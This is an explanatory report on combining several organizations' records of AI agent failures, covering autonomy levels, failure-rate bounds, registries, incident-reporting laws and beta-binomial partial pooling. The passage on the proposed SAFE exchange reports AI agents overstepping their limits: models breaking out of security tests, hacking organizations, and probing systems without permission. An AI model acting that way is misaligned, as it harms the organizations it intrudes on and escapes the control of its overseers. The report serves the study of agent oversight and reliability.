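# Pooling reliability evidence about AI agents across organizations

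## The decision and why one organization's record is often too short

Pooling reliability evidence about AI agents means using several organizations' records of the same agent to judge how often it will fail in one of them. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, issuing refunds or sending messages. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent. A deployer is an organization that uses the agent in its own operations, such as a retailer that uses it to refund customers or a bank that uses the same agent for card disputes. Each deployer must decide which actions the agent may take without a person's prior approval. This autonomy decision depends largely on how often the agent fails, and a new deployer usually has too few completed tasks to tell. Other deployers may have thousands, but the new deployer would need to obtain their records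 and work out statistically whether to count them and how much weight to give them.

### What a deployer decides

A deployer can give an agent something between full access and no access. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a four-step scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD): the system recommends and a person acts; the system proposes an action and proceeds only if a person approves; the system acts unless a person stops it; and the system acts with no human involvement. A deployer can also let the agent act and then check a sample of its work. *Soei* (2026), which proposes a way to keep verifiable records of what coding agents do, has people audit samples at the fourth of its five levels. At the fifth, the agent merges and deploys code unattended.

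A single permission setting for the whole agent would be crude, because looking up an order, refunding twenty dollars and closing an account differ in how much harm a mistake does and in whether anyone can undo it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks and, for critical tasks, permissions that vary with the risk. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) reduces the rule for each action to allow, ask or block, and software learns which to choose from a supervisor's past approvals and refusals.

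Jarmak and Ou disagree on whether a good record on one type of action should count towards another. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, would widen an agent's authority one class of action at a time and carry no evidence across. Ou's method carries evidence across in proportion to how similar the actions are. In simulation, it gave the right answer 98.7% of the time for an action it had never asked about, against 66.7% for a method that treated each tool separately. However, the supervisors were synthetic, and the method learns what a supervisor will tolerate, not how often the agent fails. The same disagreement applies on a larger scale when the evidence comes from another company.

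Firms are cautious for now. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of practitioners, 68% had agents run fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that 90% of retailers limit agents to looking things up. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) covers firms that already deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of these firms let some changes to live software through on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. In August, the share was 56%. Such a steep drop in one month may be partly due to differences in who answered.

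Graduated autonomy avoids the choice between full access and read-only access by giving an agent more permissions as it builds a good record and removing them if the record worsens. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a version for Amazon's cloud services. Every agent starts on probation, able only to read and list. A score from 0 to 100, computed over a window of its last 50 actions, then places it in one of four tiers. At the top tier, people review its actions only afterward. The agent moves up if its score stays above the threshold for the whole window, and moves down immediately if its safety score drops below a fixed floor. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets the tier separately for each skill, and its software can demote an agent on its own but needs a person's authorization to promote one.

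Such schemes depend on what reviewers notice. Weber and Taneja note that a low correction rate can mean a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking. Such inattention appears to be common. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which a research vendor had replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for the automated check, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so real workplaces may do better. Still, having a person approve every action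 is a weaker safeguard than it looks, and a clean record from an inattentive reviewer is poor evidence about the agent.

### Reliability and average accuracy

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tasks attempted, under a stated definition of failure. It equals one minus average accuracy, and two agents with the same failure rate can be very different to work with. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates reliability from accuracy along four dimensions taken from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether its performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success. Safety, which the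 paper defines narrowly, covers how often the agent breaks set constraints and how much harm follows.

Twelve metrics measure these. The formula for outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents that are both right 90% of the time can therefore score differently. One that fails on the same tenth of tasks at every attempt scores 1, and the deployer can send those tasks to a person once it knows which they are. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each task scores 0.64, and the deployer has no basis for choosing which tasks to send to a person.

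Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Over two years of model releases, accuracy had improved greatly but reliability only slightly. In the newest figures, from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across agents, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The two scales are not comparable point for point, and the group chose how to weight the components of the reliability score. A more robust finding is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. On τ-bench, the most common rule violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

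This matters more when an agent does more of the work alone. An agent that gets nine tasks in ten right can be useful to someone who checks its work, but on its own it passes its mistakes on to customers. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent would have to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before the unpredictability of its failures stopped mattering in high-stakes autonomous work. That is between one failure in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000.

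### What fifty clean refunds can show

Suppose a company has reviewed 50 refunds handled by an agent and found no failures. The observed failure rate is zero, but that doesn't show that the agent never fails. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, gives the same warning about drug trials that found no harm. The company needs to know how high the true failure rate could be without making 50 refunds with no failures a surprising result.

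Let p be the true failure rate, and assume that every refund carries the same chance of failure, independently of the others. The chance that n refunds in a row all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The bound is 5.8%, or about one refund in 17. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean run of 50 would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound shows that the record is consistent with a wide range of failure rates. An agent that fails once in 1,000 refunds would produce 50 clean ones about 95% of the time, and one that fails once in 100 would still do so about 60% of the time. The bound is not an estimate of the rate, and it does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 5.8%.

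A deployer can rearrange the formula to find how long a record it needs. For small p, this length is about 3/p, an approximation that statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's use in drug safety, where it gives an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Failure-free tasks needed |
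|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 299,572 |

Common rules for promoting agents seem weak given these numbers. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate that after ten clean approvals, an agent's failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. AWS's window is 50 actions, the same length as the refund company's record, so even a faultless run leaves the upper bound on the failure rate at 5.8%. AWS also adds other protections, including filters that block dangerous actions before they run.

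A single failure raises the number of tasks needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence from 2,995 to roughly 4,700. Even a good agent is likely to fail at least once in 2,995 tasks. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing them all without a failure. Failures also raise the requirement for looser targets. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify software that learns by trial and error, uses a target of a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, which takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do.

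The bound assumes that the cases are independent and that reviewers catch every failure. Fifty refunds for the same faulty toaster are closer to one test than to fifty. If reviewers catch half the failures, the bound doubles to 11.6%, and if they were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, it would be about 43%. That last figure is an extreme case, since checking a finished refund is a different job from clicking through requests in the middle of other work, but it shows how much the bound depends on the reviewing.

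### Waiting, or looking elsewhere

The company could keep having a person check every refund, but at ten refunds a working day, reviewing 2,995 would take 300 working days, well over a year. Testing before deployment is unlikely to fill the gap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that thorough testing of agents that work in many steps costs more than most deployers can afford. Jarmak concludes that when failures are both rare and severe, a deployment may never gather enough observations, so some actions cannot qualify for autonomy on a local record even if every outcome was clean.

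The agent is also unlikely to stay the same for that long. Between January 2026 and the final version of Princeton's results, every provider in the study released new models. The Princeton group had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published, and by August Anthropic was promoting Opus 5. In a footnote to its own comparison with a rival coding agent, Anthropic notes that the rival had released a new version the week before, which could change the results. Careful deployers re-check an agent after such changes. AWS's scheme re-tests the agent after every change to its prompt, configuration or tools, and *Soei* would demote an agent automatically if a model upgrade made its measured performance worse. A company that waits for 3,000 clean refunds may therefore no longer be running the agent that processed them.

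Other companies may also be running the current version on their own refunds. The refund company can treat their records in three ways. With no pooling, it relies on its own 50 refunds and ignores everyone else's. With complete pooling, it adds up all the companies' tasks and failures and calculates one failure rate, as though one company had handled them all. With partial pooling, it combines its own record with the group's. Its own record gets more weight when it is longer and when the companies' true failure rates differ more.

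Complete pooling produces the longest record soonest, but it can mislead because a deployment's failure rate also depends on its tasks, tools, instructions, permissions, users and oversight. Instructions alone can matter a good deal. On Princeton's tracker, the agent most sensitive to wording kept on average only 76% of its accuracy after its instructions were rephrased, and the least sensitive kept 96%. Two companies that wrote their refund policies separately could therefore see quite different failure rates from the same agent. But because they use the same agent, a weakness in handling money that appears at one may well be present at the other. The right choice depends on how much failure rates vary between deployers, which the company can't learn from its own 50 refunds.

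## Finding outside evidence and judging whether it can be used

Suppose a second retailer tells the refund company that its own agent, which runs on the same model, has made six bad refunds. The refund company can't use that number yet because it doesn't know how many refunds the agent made in total. Six bad refunds out of 600 is a failure rate of 1%, while six out of 60,000 is 0.01%. The company also doesn't know what the other retailer counts as a bad refund, which version of the agent made them, or how thoroughly anyone checked for them. Most outside evidence about AI agents has gaps like these.

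### What a usable record contains

A record that another company can use needs six fields: exposure, the agent's version and configuration, the type of task, the definition and severity of failure, the level of human oversight, and how the deployer found the failures.

Exposure is the number of tasks in which the agent could have failed. Without it, a deployer can't turn a count of failures into a rate, and counts alone can rank agents in the wrong order. An agent with three known failures in 10,000 tasks fails 100 times as often as one with 30 in ten million. The unit of exposure also matters. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as looking up an order. If an agent makes eight tool calls for each refund, one bad refund in 100 is one in 800 tool calls, and anyone who mistakes the rate per call for the rate per refund will think the agent fails one-eighth as often as it does.

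An agent's version and configuration consist of its model, instructions, tools and permissions. If a deployer changes one of these partway through recording results but keeps a single running total, the resulting failure rate is an average across two different agents. For example, if an agent fails 30 of 3,000 tasks on an old model and 2 of 2,000 on its replacement, the combined failure rate is 0.64%. The old agent failed 1% of the time and the new one 0.1%, and only the 0.1% figure is of much use to a company about to deploy the new model.

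Overall failure rates can also hide differences between tasks. Suppose an agent gets 0.2% of ordinary returns wrong and 4% of disputed ones. With the same agent and the same rules, a shop where 5% of returns are disputed will record a failure rate of 0.39%, and a shop where half are disputed will record 2.1%. If both shops report failure rates by task type, a third shop can calculate the rate for its own mix of returns.

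Deployers also differ in what they count as a failure. One retailer may count only payments of the wrong amount, while another also counts payments of the right amount that broke its rules, such as refunds made without a required receipt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that as of July 2025 there was no consensus on what an AI "incident" is. Its own working definition includes both events that caused harm and events that could have but didn't. Severity needs a separate entry, because a count of 41 failures doesn't show whether all 41 were two-dollar overpayments or one was an emptied account.

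Human oversight changes the count because reviewers hide failures by catching them. If an agent gets a share p of its refunds wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of those before any money moves, the share of refunds that go out wrong is

r = p(1 − c)

If an agent fails 2% of the time (p) and reviewers catch 80% of its failures (c), the failure rate after review (r) is 0.4%. A company that takes 0.4% for the agent's own failure rate and removes the reviewers will get 2%, five times what it expected. It could calculate p from r, since p = r/(1 − c), but when reviewers are good, the result depends heavily on the exact value of c. An r of 0.4% implies a p of 2% if reviewers catch 80% of failures, and 8% if they catch 95%. It is much better for the deployer to log every correction as a failure of the agent, even though some corrections will be matters of taste.

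Deployers who check more carefully for errors also report more of them. Suppose two retailers each run the same agent on 10,000 refunds, and it gets 1% wrong at both. One retailer audits every refund afterwards and finds 90 of its 100 errors. The other waits for complaints and finds 20, since customers who are refunded too much rarely complain. The less careful retailer's agent then appears four and a half times as reliable. A statistical model given only the two counts would treat that gap as a real difference between the deployments. Hospitals already have this problem with software that reads scans. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States and found that it was hard to get users to record the software's errors consistently, partly because doing so added to their workload.

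A random audit avoids much of this. The retailer that waits for complaints could draw 400 of its 10,000 refunds at random and have someone check each one. If four were wrong, the estimated failure rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.5%. This estimate is imprecise, and the auditor may miss errors too, but the result doesn't depend on who complains. Another company would learn more from it than from the full log with its 20 complaints.

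### What a provider can see

A provider handles traffic from all its customers, so it seems an obvious source for a pooled record. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the company's public API, the interface through which customers' software uses its models. The calls came from thousands of customers. The company's model, Claude, looked at each call with the instructions and conversation behind it, and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and separately for autonomy. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy.

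About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

A risk score is a guess at how much harm an action could do if it went wrong. The researchers did not measure whether anything went wrong, and in many cases they couldn't have, so none of these figures is a failure rate. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API calls into a session, so it can't follow a task from start to finish. It also can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered took place, and it suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

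Linking the calls would help, but it wouldn't be enough for refunds. The provider might see the call that issues a payment, but the customer's complaint or the accountant's correction comes a week later, in the retailer's own systems. A provider could therefore supply the exposure and the model version for a pooled record, but deployers would have to supply the outcomes.

The 73% figure for human involvement could be too high or too low. When the researchers checked Claude's judgments by hand, it was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes saw a human where there was none, which would make the figure too high. Some customers may also review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it, which would make the figure too low. People appeared to take part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If someone attached outcomes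 to these calls, differences between simple and complex tasks could therefore partly reflect differences in supervision.

The sample suits some deployers better than others. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, while customer service, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. Because the researchers sampled calls rather than tasks, agents that make long series of calls count for more. They also left out any group of actions with too few calls or customers, so a deployer with an unusual use may find no data on it.

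Anthropic can see much more in its own product, Claude Code, where it can link a whole session. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures are closer to a reliability record, although Claude again judged success and Anthropic's staff are unlikely to be typical users.

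Claude Code usage also shows why a deployer shouldn't count interventions as failures. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work), and experienced users did so in about 9%. Counting these interruptions as failures would make the agent look nearly twice as unreliable with experienced users. More likely, experienced users interrupt more because they approve fewer actions one by one, let the agent run, and step in when they see a problem. They may also give it harder work.

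Data of this kind would give the refund company an idea of what other deployers let their agents do and how they supervise them. The company would still need to find out how often those agents fail.

### Registries, and why agreement is not correctness

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry, Assess-AI, of roughly the kind the refund company would like. The software it covers reads scans and takes no actions, so it isn't an agent, but each hospital, like the refund company, has only a short record with a product that many others also use. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* describes how the registry works.

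For each scan, a participating site submits details of the image, the AI's result, basic facts about the patient, and the text of the radiologist's report with identifying details removed. A commercial language model then classifies the report on a narrow question, such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding inside the skull. The registry compares that classification with the AI's result and counts an agreement or a disagreement. The site gets its own rates alongside national benchmarks and the rates of similar facilities, matched on factors such as region, facility type and trauma level.

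Assess-AI does well on several of the six fields. It records software versions, imaging equipment and the number of scans, and it finds disagreements the same way everywhere, so a hospital doesn't look worse just for being diligent. It is weaker at identifying failures, because it relies on findings that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. ACR calls these findings a "surrogate ground truth", since no radiologist has checked them and language models make mistakes. Even if the model read every report perfectly, the radiologist who wrote the report could be wrong.

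Suppose the AI is wrong about a yes-or-no finding on 5% of scans and radiologists are wrong on 3%. When both are wrong about the same scan, they agree. With the AI's error rate fixed at 5%, they disagree on 8% of scans if their errors never overlap, but on only 2% if the AI is also wrong on every scan the radiologists get wrong. Shared errors are likely when some scans are hard for everyone, or when the radiologist has seen the AI's answer before writing the report. A low rate of disagreement may therefore come from an accurate AI or from radiologists who defer to it, and the kinds of data the registry collects would not directly show which.

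Other radiology sources are no better on this point. Chow and colleagues found that the most common way to monitor AI tools was to compare their results with reports after the fact, usually by hand. They describe the registry of the UK's Royal College of Radiologists as tracking where hospitals use AI but holding no data on performance.

A British study shows that agreement can change even when the AI does not. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring system at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals. The system is federated, so patient data stay at each hospital and only summary figures leave. The team ran old chest X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other, through two commercial AI products. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

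Eight readers took part, four at each trust. Each reader reviewed 180 X-rays with the AI's findings, 18 in each of ten sessions over three months, and accepted or rejected the findings. At the first trust, acceptance started at about 72% and showed no trend. At the second, it rose from about 70% to about 83% by the tenth session, according to the team's fitted model. Although neither vendor updated its product during the study, a registry that tracked only agreement would have shown the AI at the second trust improving.

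The readers at the second trust may have been deferring to the machine more (automation bias) or may have learned when to rely on it. The study can't distinguish between the two because nobody had established the right answer for each X-ray. These readers were also doctors in training who fitted the work around clinical duties, whereas those at the first trust were experienced radiographers with time set aside. The evidence is thin because each trust had only four readers, the team did not balance the difficulty of the cases, and no individual reader's results met the study's threshold for a real change.

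FAMOS has a second method that needs no right answers. It tracks how often the AI reports each finding, adjusts for the patients' age and sex, and raises an alarm when the evidence suggests that the odds of a positive result have doubled or halved. In the study, it raised three alarms for one product and one alarm for the other. Luis and colleagues caution that some may be due to chance, because they ran many tests without correcting for how many they ran. The method takes little work because no one has to check scans, but for the same reason it cannot catch an AI that has been wrong at a steady rate from the start.

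The study also had two practical problems that would affect records of agents. Readers could accept a result only if they agreed with every finding the AI reported, so the acceptance rate depended partly on how many findings a product lists. The platform also kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The second trust's data were gone before the team tried to extract them, so the figures on image quality and on changes in the AI's output cover only the first trust. A company that hopes to share its records has to decide how long to keep them, and it has to do so before anyone asks for them.

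If another retailer reports that its staff accepted 98% of its agent's refunds, that figure is also a rate of agreement. To estimate the agent's failure rate, someone who hasn't seen its decisions would have to decide a random sample of the same cases.

### Incident reports

Incident databases collect individual failures, usually the notable ones. The AI Incident Database gathers public accounts of harm involving AI. In slides on the database for NIST, the US standards institute, McGregor lists common data fields among the unresolved issues. MITRE (2024), a US research organization, worked with more than 15 companies to start a protected channel for sharing accounts of attacks and accidents. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary information sharing, in which an AI developer may informally brief a government on whatever both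 sides think useful. Such briefings may help the participants, but they don't provide a record from which anyone could calculate a rate.

None of these sources records exposure, meaning how much the agents were used. Nobody files a report when a refund goes through correctly, so the number of reports depends on how widely companies use an agent and how readily they report failures, as well as on how often it fails. Reports of drug side effects have the same gap. An incident report can still show that a failure is possible. If another retailer's agent paid a customer twice after the payment system timed out, the refund company can stage a timeout and see what its own agent does.

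Some laws now require reporting, but they target more serious events than a bad refund. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice published with draft guidance and a reporting template, gave August 2026 as the start date. The EU has since postponed the main rules for these systems, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gives standalone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Since Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, it will probably produce few reports before then. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and a way for Brussels to buy time.

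Even after 2027, a refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk categories, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Banks would report little more, because in financial services only incidents that involve fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals, trigger an additional report under the AI Act, according to the legal news service Mondaq. The most powerful general-purpose models come under a separate duty in Article 55. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company may group similar incidents together, so the number of reports wouldn't be a reliable count of failures.

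In the United States, the reporting laws cover developers of frontier models, the models that require the most computation. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that some of its key definitions now match California's. Davis Polk, a law firm, points out that all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, although the heaviest obligations apply only to large developers.

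New York sets a very high threshold for reporting AI incidents. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that critical safety incidents include loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make it up), that causes death or injury. A developer has 72 hours to report one to the state. The reports are exempt from New York's public records law, so deployers will not be able to read them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York pass them to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help regulators, but not deployers such as retailers.

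### A proposed exchange, and insurers' claims

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would include deployers. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened a draft for public comment on 4 August 2026. NVIDIA, Cisco, Hugging Face and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, wrote the draft after AI models broke out of security tests in a series of incidents. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI's models had hacked several organizations, including Hugging Face.

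Members would report cases in which an AI system enters someone else's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), they would file a confidential first report within four business days, followed by a preliminary public report within 30 days where appropriate and an update on repairs within 90. They would also preserve the agent's prompts, tool calls, permissions and step-by-step traces. Another deployer could use that evidence to tell whether its own agent has the same weakness, which is difficult to do from a newspaper account.

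Members would report certain near misses too. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who expects these to be the most valuable part, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails to get through never makes the news. Differences in detection also matter most for near misses. A company without detailed logs won't notice that its agent tried to cross a boundary and failed, so its clean record will be very weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

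SAFE wouldn't produce a failure rate for refunds because it covers security incidents, and overpaying a customer isn't one. Published descriptions of the draft also don't mention a count of successful tasks. If members reported the number of tasks each month by agent version and type of task, the exchange could calculate how often security incidents occur. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, so the exchange might lack those providers' information about some of the most widely used models. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists SAFE as a current request for comments, so there are no SAFE records to pool yet.

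Insurers that cover losses from AI agents would have a list of customers who had no loss, which incident databases lack. An insurer could divide its claims by its policies to get a rough loss rate. It could share its own data, but it might equally want data from others, since *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident reports.

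Claims would be a poor substitute for records of failures, though. Insurers measure exposure in policy-years, but in one year one customer's agent may handle 500 tasks and another's five million. Insurers also never see small losses. If a retailer has a $10,000 deductible and its agent overpays 200 customers by $40 each, the retailer loses $8,000 and has nothing to claim. Insurers' records would be more informative about large losses, which a single deployer's log is least likely to contain. To calculate a rate per task, an insurer would have to ask for task counts and agent versions when customers renew, much as car insurers ask for annual mileage.

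For now, the refund company would probably do best to ask another deployer directly for refunds by type, the agent version that handled them, and the results of an audit of a random sample. The other sources can help it decide what to ask and what to test.

| Source | Version and configuration | Task type | Failure and severity | Exposure | Human oversight | How failures come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
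| Anthropic's tool-call study | Partly visible to the provider | Yes, as judged by Claude | Potential risk only | Tool calls, not tasks | Estimated, with errors both ways | No outcome data |
| Assess-AI | Software version and equipment | Type of scan and finding | Disagreement with the radiologist's report | Number of scans | Unclear whether the radiologist saw the AI's result first | Same automated comparison at every site |
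| FAMOS | Two products, no updates during the study | Chest X-rays | Readers' rejections; no established right answers | 898 and 564 X-rays | Readers saw the AI's output | Readers' decisions and statistical alarms |
| AI Incident Database | Depends on the public account | Depends on the public account | Notable harms | None | Depends on the public account | Publicity |
| Mandatory incident reports | For regulators, where the report includes it | For regulators, where the report includes it | Serious harm, as each law defines it | None | For regulators, where the report includes it | The company notices and reports |
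| SAFE (proposed) | Prompts, tool calls and permissions | Recoverable from traces | Security incidents and some near misses | None in published descriptions | Partly recoverable from traces | Members notice and report |
| Insurers' claims | Only if the insurer asks | Only if the insurer asks | Insured losses above the deductible | Policies, not tasks | Only if the insurer asks | The customer notices and claims |

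## Estimating a local failure rate by partial pooling

Suppose the refund company asks other retailers for their records and five send usable ones. Each ran the same version of the agent on 1,000 refunds of the same kind, audited all of them, and used the same definition of failure. They found 4, 10, 17, 28 and 41 failures, so their failure rates run from 0.4% to 4.1%. The refund company has handled only 50 refunds, with no failures. To combine the six records by partial pooling, it needs a model of how the deployers' failure rates are related.

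### A model with two levels

The lower level of the model describes chance within one deployment. Deployer i has a true failure rate pᵢ, which nobody can observe directly, and sees yᵢ failures in nᵢ tasks. If tasks fail independently, yᵢ follows a binomial distribution, as the number of heads does in a series of coin tosses. The upper level describes differences between deployments. It treats each pᵢ as a draw from one distribution that all the deployers share. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. In symbols, where ~ means "follows":

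yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

pᵢ ~ Beta(μs, (1 − μ)s)

Here μ is the average failure rate across deployers, and s sets how tightly the deployers' rates cluster around it. The standard deviation of the rates is √(μ(1 − μ)/(s + 1)). If the average is 2%, deployers' rates typically differ from it by about 1.4 percentage points when s is 100 and by about 0.14 percentage points when s is 10,000.

A single shared distribution makes sense only if the deployments are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, there is no reason to expect one to fail more often than another. If the refund company knew that it handled far more disputed returns than the other five, it would have to adjust for that before pooling.

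The shared distribution becomes the refund company's prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before the company looks at its own record. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the chance of seeing that record. Leaving out constants, the two parts are

prior: p^(μs − 1) × (1 − p)^((1 − μ)s − 1)

chance of y failures in n tasks: p^y × (1 − p)^(n − y)

Multiplying them adds the exponents, so the result, called the posterior, is another Beta distribution:

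Beta(μs + y, (1 − μ)s + n − y)

The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record of s tasks with μs failures. The mean of the posterior is the total number of failures, real and imagined, divided by the total number of tasks, and it splits into two parts:

(μs + y)/(s + n) = [n/(n + s)] × (y/n) + [s/(n + s)] × μ

The first part is the deployer's own failure rate, y/n, multiplied by n/(n + s). This multiplier, called the credibility weight, is the share of the estimate that comes from the deployer's own record. The rest comes from the group's average. If s is 100, the deployer's own record has a weight of one third after 50 tasks, half after 100 tasks, and 90% after 900 tasks.

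### Working out s from the other deployers

The average of the five failure rates is 2%. Their variance, the usual measure of spread, is 0.0002175, but not all of that reflects real differences. Even if all five agents had a true failure rate of exactly 2%, chance would make the counts differ. The variance from chance alone is μ(1 − μ)/n, which is 0.02 × 0.98/1,000, or 0.0000196. Subtracting it leaves about 0.000198 for real differences between deployers. Setting that equal to the Beta distribution's variance gives

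s + 1 = 0.0196/0.000198 ≈ 99

so s is about 98, or 100 in round numbers. The prior is then Beta(2, 98), equivalent to two failures in 100 tasks.

The 5,000 audited refunds are worth only 100 of the company's own because s measures how alike the deployers are, and longer records from the same five would not make them more alike. If each had run a million refunds and seen the same failure rates, s would be slightly lower, at about 89, because there would be almost no chance variation to subtract.

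Insurers have used this weight for decades. In 1970, the actuaries Hans Bühlmann and Erwin Straub published a formula for setting the premium of a customer with a short claims history. Their weight is n/(n + k), where k is the average variance of a single outcome within a customer divided by the variance of the true rates between customers. Under the Beta model, the within-customer variance is μ(1 − μ)s/(s + 1) and the between-customer variance is μ(1 − μ)/(s + 1), so k equals s.

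The Bühlmann–Straub formula uses only averages and variances, so it works even if the deployers' rates don't follow a Beta distribution. It also handles records of different lengths, which matters because a deployer with 200 refunds has five times as much chance variation in its failure rate as one with 1,000. But it gives only an estimate, whereas the Beta model also gives an upper bound.

Nuclear engineers fit the same Beta model to components that sit idle until an emergency. The nuclear safety report *Properties of parameter estimation techniques for a beta-binomial failure model* examines five ways to fit it, including the method described above of matching averages and variances.

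### The refund company's estimate

Updating the Beta(2, 98) prior with 50 tasks and no failures gives Beta(2, 148). Its mean is 2/150, or 1.3%, and 95% of the distribution lies below 3.1%. Without pooling, the upper bound was 5.8%.

If the model and its prior are right, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3.1%. The 5.8% can't be interpreted this way. Most managers want a direct probability like this, but it depends on the other deployers being comparable.

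Complete pooling would give the company 100 failures in 5,050 tasks, a rate of 2.0% with an upper bound of about 2.3%. That bound is falsely precise, because two of the five retailers had failure rates above it, at 2.8% and 4.1%, and a sixth company could easily have one too. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, and the same distinction applies to deployers. The 2.3% is a reasonable bound on the average rate in these six deployments, but the refund company needs a bound on its own rate.

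| Method | Weight on own record | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 100% | 0% | 5.8% |
| Partial pooling, s = 20 | 71% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Partial pooling, s = 100 | 33% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Partial pooling, s = 500 | 9% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Complete pooling | 1% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

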